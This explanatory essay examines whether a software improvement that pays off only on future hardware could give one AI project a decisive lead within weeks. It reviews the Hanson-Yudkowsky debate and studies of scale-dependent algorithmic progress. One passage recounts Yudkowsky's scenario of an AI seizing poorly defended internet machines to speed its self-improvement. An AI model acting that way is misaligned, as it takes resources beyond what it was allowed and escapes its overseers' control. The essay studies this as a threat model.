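# Whether a software improvement that needs future hardware could give one AI project a decisive lead within weeks

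## The question and the argument behind it

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers write only a small part of a modern model. Its behavior is mostly determined by a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are found through training. In training, the model makes a prediction on an example, a formula measures how wrong the prediction is, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over an enormous body of text, images or other data. The amount of arithmetic used to train or run a model is called compute. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

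A developer who wants a better model can buy more compute or change the software, which includes how the model's parts are arranged, how it is trained and what data it uses. A software change that gets better results from the same compute is an algorithmic improvement. Its size can be measured by the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Some improvements are scale-independent, so a tenfold gain on a small machine is also a tenfold gain in a data centre. Others are scale-dependent, meaning the gain changes with the amount of compute. A hardware-gated improvement is the extreme case, where the benefit appears only, or mainly, above some amount of compute.

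As an invented example, suppose a new method matches the old one at a certain amount of compute (the crossover point), and its gain grows from there as the square root of compute. On a machine 100 times larger than the crossover point, the gain is tenfold. A rival using the old method would need 1,000 times the crossover compute to match that result, but an identical machine provides only 100 times. On a machine 10,000 times larger than the crossover point, the gain is a hundredfold. If the same formula holds below the crossover point, the new method is worse than the old one there, and anyone who tried it on a small machine would reasonably discard it.

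Now suppose that one project holds such a method when the large machines finally arrive. Could it go, within weeks, from being one competitor among several to a position from which it could prevail over all the others? (The better-known idea of a hardware overhang runs in the opposite order: the hardware is already in place, and a newly found algorithm can use it at once.)

### Three kinds of lead

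People who talk about an AI race often use "ahead" to mean quite different things. One meaning is having the highest-scoring model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. That lead may last only until a competitor's next release, and it brings publicity and some customers but no power over anybody.

A firm with a lasting commercial lead sells the better or cheaper product for years, so it can earn more, hire more people and buy more machines than its competitors. But those competitors may well stay in business, and governments still have courts, taxes and armies that they can use against the firm.

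A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could prevail over all rivals together, whether or not it does so. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the advantage is relative to the holder's situation, since a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because the holder may also need to be safe from existing and future attacks. The American monopoly on atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949 shows how hard it is to judge whether an advantage is decisive. Historians can still argue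 about whether the small early stock would have been enough to subdue the Soviet Union, let alone all rivals together.

Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Here it counts as fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days and his slow one decades or centuries, so two writers who both say "slow" may mean very different speeds. The textbook section *Takeoff* distinguishes takeoff speed, which is how quickly things change once advanced AI arrives, from timelines, which concern when it arrives.

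The speed of an AI takeoff matters partly because it affects who ends up in control. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff gives governments and firms time to see what is happening, and the outcome depends on competition among many of them. In a fast takeoff there is little warning, and whoever has the first such system controls the process. But a fast takeoff would not necessarily give one project a decisive advantage, because many projects could take off in the same month. A single firm could also gain such an advantage gradually, over a decade. The "weeks" in the question are counted from when the necessary hardware becomes available, and AI may or may not have passed human level by then.

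### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The best-known debate over whether one AI project could get far ahead of the others took place on a blog in late 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), whose title uses "foom" as slang for a very sudden takeoff. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10%.

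Hanson had projected from earlier accelerations in growth that the next one would take a few years at most and would leave the world economy doubling every week to month, where a doubling now takes more than a decade. But he doubted that the growth would be local, with one small group growing very fast while everyone else barely grew.

Hanson's case began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which collects tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Its commercial lead would then be broad enough to be decisive. The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team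 had dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives the same view more generally, that innovation is mostly lots of little things, with a few bigger things once in a while. In a passage from his book *Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson describes the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI software.

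Engelbart is a single case, and Yudkowsky thought it a poor comparison. A better mouse does little to speed up the design of the next mouse, whereas an AI that improves AI software applies its improvements to itself. He expected AI capability to rise over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

One route that Yudkowsky (2008) described in *Hard Takeoff* is close to the present question. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take another fifty years. It then gains far more computing power by seizing poorly defended machines on the internet or by renting them. The effect depends on the algorithm. With a stupid one, he wrote, a few orders of magnitude more compute produce only a linear increase in performance. With a middling one, 10,000 times the compute might make improvement ten times faster,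 and every later improvement would then run on the enlarged stock of machines. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which can go critical just because someone adds more uranium.

The figures were guesses. Yudkowsky did not believe that any mathematics could predict the course of such an event, and a reader replied that he therefore had no basis for saying it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that the range of speeds humans could follow is narrow, and that an AI would most likely fall outside it, being either too slow to matter or too fast to track. The reader objected that humans do all the early work on the AI, and that it would still depend on them for a time to build its parts, so its progress would at first be tied to human timescales. This objection seems right for that early period, and it bears directly on any claim that a project could gain a decisive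 lead within weeks.

Despite their different estimates, Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what decides how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Hanson listed some fifteen factors, and Yudkowsky accepted them all and added others, including how fast a competitor's output becomes its own input. On Hanson's list, the gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if past wins help bring further wins, and if competitors start with unequal resources. It narrows if information leaks, if everyone works to shared standards, and if firms need inputs from one another. Hanson also thought that these gaps had shrunk over history. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every other, while farming and industry produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers, mainly, he believed, because information had come to leak more easily.

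Both wrote before the present kind of AI existed, and later events have supported Hanson on some points. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their predictions, judges Hanson more accurate on compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's, while Hanson held that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, which is roughly what happened after 2012. The essay also favors Hanson on sharing, since most developers now build on one family of designs and an improvement to it helps them all. Some readers disputed part of that verdict, because developers still cannot simply transfer what one language model has learned to another.

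The importance of compute makes Yudkowsky's small team in a basement a less likely winner. But it also makes it easier to believe that some ideas are useless until machines are big enough, and it suggests another candidate, a rich laboratory that can get those machines first.

### Five premises

The argument that such a laboratory could win within weeks is a reconstruction. Bostrom supplied the end state and Yudkowsky the sudden windfall of hardware, while the clearest statement of what would have to be true comes from Hanson, who doubts the conclusion. It needs five premises:

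1. Some software improvements pay off only on more hardware, and the payoff can be large.
2. One project could hold such an improvement alone.
3. The hardware and the training could follow quickly.
4. The gain would be large, or would feed on itself, with AI doing the work of improving AI.
5. The project could turn the gain into power within weeks, before rivals catch up or society adapts.

Several of these premises correspond to factors on Hanson's list. Premise 1 is a strong form of his point about a few crucial choices, premise 2 fails if information leaks, and premise 4 is the factor Yudkowsky added. Premise 5 has the least support in the 2008 exchange, and the slow payoff of earlier technologies counts most against it.

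The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts add up quickly. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. At 40% each it is 1%, and at 63% it is 10%, so a difference of about twenty points per premise is enough to separate two people as far apart as Hanson and Yudkowsky, though they were estimating a related event and did not divide it up this way. These calculations cover only one route, and a project might reach a decisive advantage by another. The premises are also not independent. If the gain is enormous, for example, it matters less that the secret gets out a month later.

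A slower version of the argument, in which the lead builds up over years, doesn't need premise 3, because a project that keeps its advantage can wait for chips, power and training runs. It needs only a weaker form of premise 5, since the project must still turn ability into power before its rivals do but has years to build factories, sign contracts and win over officials. Even premise 1 becomes optional, because a long run of ordinary, scale-independent improvements could add up to the same lead. Some form of premise 4 is still necessary, though the gain could accumulate gradually. Premise 2 becomes harder to satisfy. Luck and discipline may keep a secret for six weeks, but over six years employees change jobs, rivals run their own experiments and governments start asking questions. The project would then need some other barrier, such as control of the hardware or far more money than anyone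 else.

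## Software improvements that need more hardware

The first premise, that some software improvements pay off only on more hardware, covers several very different situations. Letting the compute-equivalent gain vary with scale helps separate them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines this gain as a function of compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with the old method and compute C. If the new method gives equally good results with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. A value below 1 means the new method is worse there.

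In these terms, an improvement is hardware-gated if f rises well above 1 only beyond some amount of compute. Below that amount, f is about 1 or lower, or has no value because the new method doesn't run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between scale-independent and scale-dependent improvements with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, assumed to be a straight line. A scale-independent improvement shifts the whole line, while a scale-dependent one changes its slope.

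### Four ways to depend on hardware

Some algorithms cannot run at all on a smaller machine, usually because it has too little memory, but such cases are less common than they seem. In the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a blog post about chess programs, one participant noted that older processors can use at most 4 gigabytes of memory, which would rule out larger models. Another replied that these models could still run, but more slowly, because a program can load a neural network one layer at a time. A very slow method is little better than an impossible one for a firm with a product to sell, but researchers can still test it years before it becomes practical.

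Other algorithms run on a small machine but are slower there than the old method. Ordinary computing has many examples. If the old method takes n × n steps to process n records and the new one takes 1,000 × n, the new one is ten times slower with 100 records but ten times faster with 10,000. The crossover point, where both take the same number of steps, is 1,000 records.

Researchers have measured a crossover in language models too. Most of these models are autoregressive, which means they learn to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in tokens that have been blanked out at random. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each type on small, fixed collections of text, with repeated passes over the same text. With 100 million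 tokens and a single pass, diffusion did far worse, with an error score of 10.65 against 7.07. But the autoregressive models reached their best score, 3.71, after about 50 passes and then began to overfit (fit the quirks of that particular text). The diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes, when they reached 3.55. No autoregressive model in the experiment reached that score with any amount of compute. In such a case f has no finite value, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

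This crossover point rises with the amount of distinct text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar crossover, which came later with more or better text and earlier with larger models. In the formula that Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted, the crossover rises a little faster than the square of the amount of distinct text, so ten times as much text raises it about 150-fold. For 100 million tokens, the formula puts the crossover near 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a small training run by current standards. For ten trillion tokens, it gives more than 10³⁰ FLOP, over a thousand times the largest runs so far. That figure extrapolates the fit by five orders of magnitude and deserves little trust. Still, a hardware-gated improvement might well look like this before the hardware arrives, as a published method that the largest projects have good reason not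 to use yet.

Crossovers also occur with designs other than diffusion. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs and found that the best one can change with scale.

An improvement may also help at every scale but help large projects more. If both lines on the graph are straight and their slopes differ, they must cross somewhere, so the crossover in these cases is often just at a scale so small that nobody works below it. Real curves can be less regular. Gundlach and colleagues analysed a change in the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. As compute grew, the newer rule's advantage first shrank almost to nothing and then widened. Improvements of this type are not strictly gated, and everyone has a reason to adopt them early. Any surprise would come from how large the gain later becomes.

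Finally, some algorithms may be discoverable only through large experiments, even if they might work well on a small machine once found. In practice, an algorithm that needs large hardware to work well is often also hard to discover without it, because its poor results in small tests make it hard to recognise as a good one. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the vision transformer, which applies a language-model design to images and excels at large scale but might not stand out at small scale. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of favouring a weak idea because they compared it with a badly tuned competitor.

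It is hard to say how often discovery needs large machines. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations and estimated the compute used to develop each. Nine used a negligible amount because the new method gives results mathematically identical to the old one's, so nobody needs a long training run to check it. Even those nine needed substantial hardware for a short test at scale. Across the catalogue, experiments used more compute when developers had more hardware. This fits the idea that discovery depends on hardware, but we would see the same pattern if developers simply used whatever machines they owned.

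The discovery problem makes it hard for a project to have a finished method ready before the machines arrive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that people have no incentive to look for algorithms they lack the compute to use, and couldn't validate them if they found any. Until the machines arrive, the project has something closer to a promising guess. It can improve the guess by measuring the slope of the method's scaling curve in small runs and extrapolating. But small errors in the slope grow large over several orders of magnitude, and the project would be committing an expensive machine based on that extrapolation.

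### Hardware overhang

*Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a hardware overhang, in which the machines already exist when the new software arrives and the software may need only a small fraction of them. The software's owner could then run a great many copies almost immediately.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) says that if the software comes first, somebody will probably build the first powerful system while it is still very expensive, and such systems will stay rare for a time. This makes a sudden lead from an improvement that needs more hardware somewhat less likely, because a project that has only just obtained enough compute has little to spare for running copies. The point is weaker for present AI models, since the machines that trained a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

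Chess gives a rough idea of how large an overhang can be. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a 1994 personal computer, though one with far more memory than almost anybody had then. With better software, a desktop computer could therefore have matched Deep Blue about three years before its win. The follow-up post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, estimates the overhang at about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. However, chess programs built on neural networks lost more of their strength on slow machines than conventional programs did. Part of their advantage exists only on modern hardware, so they are also an example of scale dependence.

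In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed two matches to separate better programming from adaptation to bigger computers, and offered a prize for running them. The first match would run the old program on the hardware of its own day and measure how little compute the new program needs to beat it. The second would run the new program on modern hardware and measure how much compute the old program needs to compete. In his illustration, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The software gain would then be 100-fold at the old scale and 10,000-fold at the new one, so much of what looks like better programming would be adaptation to bigger computers.

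People often object that pausing AI research would create an overhang. They worry that if hardware kept improving during a five-year ban, developers could use the accumulated hardware all at once when the ban ended. Heninger (2023) looked for precedents in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and concluded that there were none.

### Hanson's coincidence

Hanson, the economist from the 2008 debate, wrote in a 2013 blog post that algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate to computer hardware, well within a factor of two. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, which hardly any other useful product could match. The similarity puzzled him because chips are made by huge companies with large research budgets and close coordination, while algorithms come mostly from many small artisans who watch and copy one another.

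Of the possible common causes of progress in hardware and algorithms, he thought it more plausible that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but can't explore most of them because their computers are too small. Better hardware lets them try more ideas, and some of those beat the best existing method. He found three other explanations less convincing. One was that digital technologies improve quickly in general, but plenty of them do not. Another was that better software tools speed up both fields, but people in those fields rarely gave the tools much credit. The third was that better algorithms lead to better hardware, which did not match what he had heard.

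In a note added to the post, Hanson described another way that hardware could control the pace. His main explanation concerns ideas that nobody has been able to find, but people might also already know of better algorithms that don't work on smaller machines. Algorithms differ in their overhead, which is the computation they need before they start to help, and in their asymptotic efficiency, which is how slowly the computation they need grows as the task gets larger. In the example with the records, the factor of 1,000 is the overhead. As computers grow, programmers may gradually be switching to algorithms with more overhead and better asymptotic efficiency.

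A good example of the second kind came in 2012, when a team led by Geoffrey Hinton won an image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 25% for everyone else. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method, attributed the win to a "relatively well established method" and an extremely efficient program for graphics processors. The team could train a model in about a week on one machine, and then spent eight months trying variations.

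Hanson used his explanation to predict that parallel algorithms would keep improving as before, while serial ones would improve more slowly. He expected this because processors were still gaining at parallel work, where many steps run at once, but had nearly stopped getting faster at serial work, where each step waits for the last. Once limits on electrical power also slowed the growth of parallel hardware, he expected progress in algorithms to slow by a comparable amount. He also concluded that governments should subsidise hardware research over research on algorithms, because better algorithms would follow anyway, if a little later.

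The figures came from a draft by Katja Grace, a researcher then visiting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) surveyed logic puzzles, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Overall, Grace estimated that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. Chess programs had gained about fifty rating points a year for four decades, and about half of that seemed to come from hardware, although the estimates were very noisy. She could not tell how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware and how much from algorithms.

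The coincidence looks weaker, however, where Grace's data are better. A millionfold gain in forty years is a doubling every two years. In contests for solving logic puzzles on fixed hardware, programs improved by only 5 to 15% a year. Better algorithms alone did make one production-planning problem about twice as fast to solve every year between 1988 and 2003, but Grace thought somebody had very likely picked this example for its large speedups. She trusted contests more than retrospective accounts because the organisers choose the problems before they know the results. Giving contests more weight suggests that algorithms sometimes improved much more slowly than hardware.

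Hanson's explanation could still be right, since hardware might limit algorithms even if the two improve at different rates. Later measurements on language models also fit his added note fairly well. He inferred that self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains. An AI rewriting its own software on a fixed stock of machines would soon have the same problem as human researchers, who have many ideas but too little compute to test or use them. His explanation therefore supports the sudden-lead argument's claim that some software improvements need more hardware, but weakens its claim that software gains lead to further software gains.

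There are two replies to the inference. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, researchers may have found algorithms suited to growing compute because compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they (or an AI in their place) might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The second reply is from *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It describes compute as opening up new pools of possible algorithms. If each scale has its own supply of ideas, past gains are a worse guide to future ones. A future pool may be poorer than earlier ones, or it may be so much richer that a search would find a great deal even with compute fixed at some level much higher than today's.

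### How the gain grows past the crossover

None of this settles how suddenly an improvement that needs more hardware would start to help. A scaling law usually splits a model's error into a part that no amount of compute removes and a reducible part that shrinks as compute grows. Suppose the reducible error is proportional to compute to the power −0.05 with the old algorithm and −0.07 with the new one, and the two curves cross at an amount of compute C₀.

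If x = C/C₀ is compute measured in multiples of the crossover, the new algorithm's error is proportional to x^−0.07. To reach the same error, the old algorithm needs y units of compute, where y^−0.05 = x^−0.07, so y = x^1.4. The gain is y/x = x^0.4, or (C/C₀)^0.4.

This calculation starts from the new algorithm's budget, which is useful for working out what a given machine can do. Gundlach and colleagues start from the old algorithm's budget. The old algorithm with x units then matches the new one with x^(5/7) units, and the gain is (C/C₀)^(2/7). Both formulas describe the same pair of curves but give quite different gains at a given budget, so comparing published gains requires knowing which algorithm's budget each one uses.

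| Compute, as a multiple of C₀ | Gain, by the new algorithm's budget | Gain, by the old algorithm's budget | Reducible error of the new algorithm against the old, on equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5% higher |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | equal |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4% lower |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 9% lower |
| 1,000 | 16 | 7.2 | 13% lower |
| 10,000 | 40 | 14 | 17% lower |

The exponents are invented, but their ratio is realistic. Gundlach and colleagues fitted −0.067 for the LSTM, an older type of language model, and −0.093 for the Transformer, the design that replaced it. Those values give gain exponents of 0.39 and 0.28, almost the same as those used here.

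The gain from the new algorithm grows gradually past the crossover point, C₀. A project that moves from C₀ to a machine ten times larger gets a gain of 2.5, and it needs about 300 times the crossover compute to reach a gain of ten. At ten times the crossover compute, a rival with an equal machine and the old algorithm has an error only about 5% higher. That difference might be worth a lot commercially, but it is hardly a decisive advantage.

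A steeper curve changes the size of the gain more than its suddenness. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contains a deliberately extreme model in which capability is training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the amount of compute. If the algorithms are already far better than the machines can exploit, doubling the compute quadruples capability. Even here, the gain over an older algorithm grows smoothly, in proportion to compute, and reaches tenfold at ten times the compute where the older algorithm hits its limit.

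Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may be the best candidate for a more abrupt improvement. In this method, a model attempts problems such as mathematics exercises, software checks the answers, and training reinforces the successful attempts. If a model never succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce, so the method may have almost no effect below some scale and a large effect above it. Forethought thinks the method's benefits probably depend strongly on scale, but it found no conclusive evidence. Success rates may also rise gradually with scale, which would make the change less abrupt.

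With curves like these, a sudden jump requires one of two things, the first of which is a jump in compute. If a project goes from the compute at the crossover point to 1,000 times as much in a single step, it reaches a gain of 16 without the years in which that gain would otherwise have built up in public view. Most of the increase in its abilities would still come from the compute, which a rival with the same machine would also have.

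The second case is an algorithm discovered long after hardware has passed its crossover point. If compute has already reached 10,000 times that point, the discoverer gets a 40-fold gain as soon as training is complete. Forethought gives the example of an improvement that yields a threefold gain today but might yield a hundredfold gain if it were discovered later. This is a hardware overhang, though, and rivals have the hardware too. Such a late discovery also becomes less likely as the potential gain grows. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, so researchers could hardly have missed it for long.

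## How much past AI progress depended on scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had fallen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They modelled progress as a function of time alone, so their estimate doesn't show whether a laboratory with little compute gained as much as one with a lot. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out by reconstructing the total gain from individual improvements.

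### One improvement at a time

Their first method was ablation, undoing one improvement at a time in a modern model and measuring how much more compute the model then needs. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each variant, they measured the compute needed to bring the prediction error down to 5.3, the lowest level that every variant could reach.

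Most of the improvements were small. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers in each layer at the start of the layer's calculation instead of the end. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding each token's position gave 1.44-fold. Changing the schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%.

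The gains from separate changes also didn't multiply as people usually assume. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55x gain, but the measured gain was 1.33x. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplication predicted 21.7x and the experiment gave 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so this test would overstate how much of the progress came from better engines.

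Some improvements are hard to test on such a small model, so the team relied on other people's estimates: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better training text and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all the gains together gives a reconstructed total of about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold, which is 290 times as large.

### LSTMs and Transformers at different scales

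The missing factor might exist only on larger machines. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models, with sizes ranging from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 29 million. The first was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The second was the modern Transformer, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and can process a whole passage at once. The third was a "retro" Transformer, with the four post-2017 changes reversed.

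They then fitted a scaling law to the best results of each family, after subtracting an error of 1.9 that they attributed to the unpredictability of the text itself. The LSTM and the modern Transformer had the exponents given earlier, −0.067 and −0.093, and the retro Transformer's was −0.089. So most of the change in slope came from the switch to the Transformer, and little came from the later changes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute in use in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

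If we extend the same two curves to lower compute, they cross near 10¹³ FLOP, which a single current graphics processor can perform in well under a second. This estimate is only as reliable as the fit, but it suggests that the Transformer was never gated in the strict sense. It helped at any scale a language researcher would have used, and helped large projects more.

### The Chinchilla correction

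The other large scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as only C^0.27. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 result to the small size of the models, the parameters left out of the count, and a fixed warmup period at the start of training.

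Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction instead of measuring it. They took the formula that Hoffmann's team had fitted as the truth:

error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With ten times the compute, a developer who follows Kaplan's rule builds a model 5.4 times larger but trains it on only 1.9 times as much text. The last term then shrinks too slowly, and at large scale it accounts for most of the reducible error. Putting Kaplan's values of N and D into the formula, and asking how little compute the corrected rule would need for the same error, gives the following gains:

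| Compute spent under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from the corrected rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

This is much closer to a hardware-gated improvement. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, hardly anyone would have noticed the difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from 2026, suggests that the correction took until 2022 because it hadn't mattered much before then and because finding it required a series of very large training runs. The calculated gain may overstate the real one, since it isn't clear which developers followed Kaplan's rule.

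### The total, and why it depends on the baseline

At the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the reconstruction gives a gain of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them by their logarithms, and on that measure the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. (Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and Forethought both quote totals above 20,000. These come from an earlier version of the study, which extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2025.)

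The same method gives a total algorithmic gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Moore's law alone would have improved hardware about 32-fold over a decade, so somebody working on a very small machine throughout would have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips.

These results also mean that the measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. An ordinary "dense" Transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into smaller sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters for the same amount of arithmetic. Suppose that a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model every year, with more compute each time but no other change, and that the design always gives a 2-fold gain over a dense Transformer. Algorithmic progress is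 then zero relative to the dense Transformer, because the gain stays the same, but the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* applies this to estimates like the 22,000. If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs was ten times larger in 2025 than in 2018, a fitted trend would show algorithms improving tenfold over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year, even though the only changes were the switch to Transformers in 2018 and larger training runs afterward. By the essay's estimate, improvements to the core learning method other than the Transformer have added less than a factor of ten since 2018.

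### A second study

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had argued earlier, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, that the largest gains depend on compute. They worked mostly from published results. In the original tests of the Transformer on translation, for instance, a competing model took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, while a Transformer that did at least as well took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a more than 20-fold gain. A second comparison gives a gain of more than 50-fold. They estimate a 7- to 11-fold gain from mixture-of-experts. Of the three improvements they class as scale-independent, two gave gains of about 1.7-fold each, and the third saved time without reducing the amount of arithmetic. Josephson (2025), one of the co-authors, says in a summary, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

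But a large gain at one scale isn't evidence that the gain grows with scale. Showing that takes results from at least two scales, and the study offers few. The team trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, with and without each change. Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, scored 0.52 on the smaller model and 0.96 on the larger. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by letting parts of the model share stored data, went from 0.67 to 0.93. Sanderson and colleagues interpret these increases as the expected pattern. But all four scores are below 1, so the experiment never reached a scale where either method helped.

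The first version of the study tested only multi-query attention. Readers objected that the experiment looked only at training, while the method is meant to make a finished model more efficient to run. They also pointed out that the Transformer and mixture-of-experts both first appeared in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a method's large eventual gain doesn't imply that discovering it takes a lot of compute.

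The second version's results also have problems. On the larger model, both methods reached a lower error than the unmodified baseline, which by the study's definition should mean a gain above 1. The combined gain from three supposedly scale-independent improvements fell from 3.5 on the smaller model to 1.8 on the larger. The study had so few runs over such a narrow range that these differences may be mostly noise. The evidence for scale dependence therefore comes largely from Gundlach's LSTM runs and the calculation for Chinchilla.

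### Mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold gain. Forethought thinks this was too cautious, and cites two studies in which the gain is larger and grows with compute. In the more thorough one, *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They found that the gain follows a power law in compute, and predicted that a design using about 3% of its experts for each token would give a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP. To check this, they trained one such model and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. This was a single test, and because both models trained on the same amount of text, it didn't let each design use its own best balance of model size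 and text.

Forethought's other source, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), puts the gain at 20 for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP and at more than 40 for budgets above 10²⁵. Other estimates are far lower. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes an earlier model in the same series as Tian's, gives about 3 at 10²¹ FLOP and a little over 3.5 at 10²⁴. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), the new design saves 40% of the compute in an example at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is a gain of 1.7.

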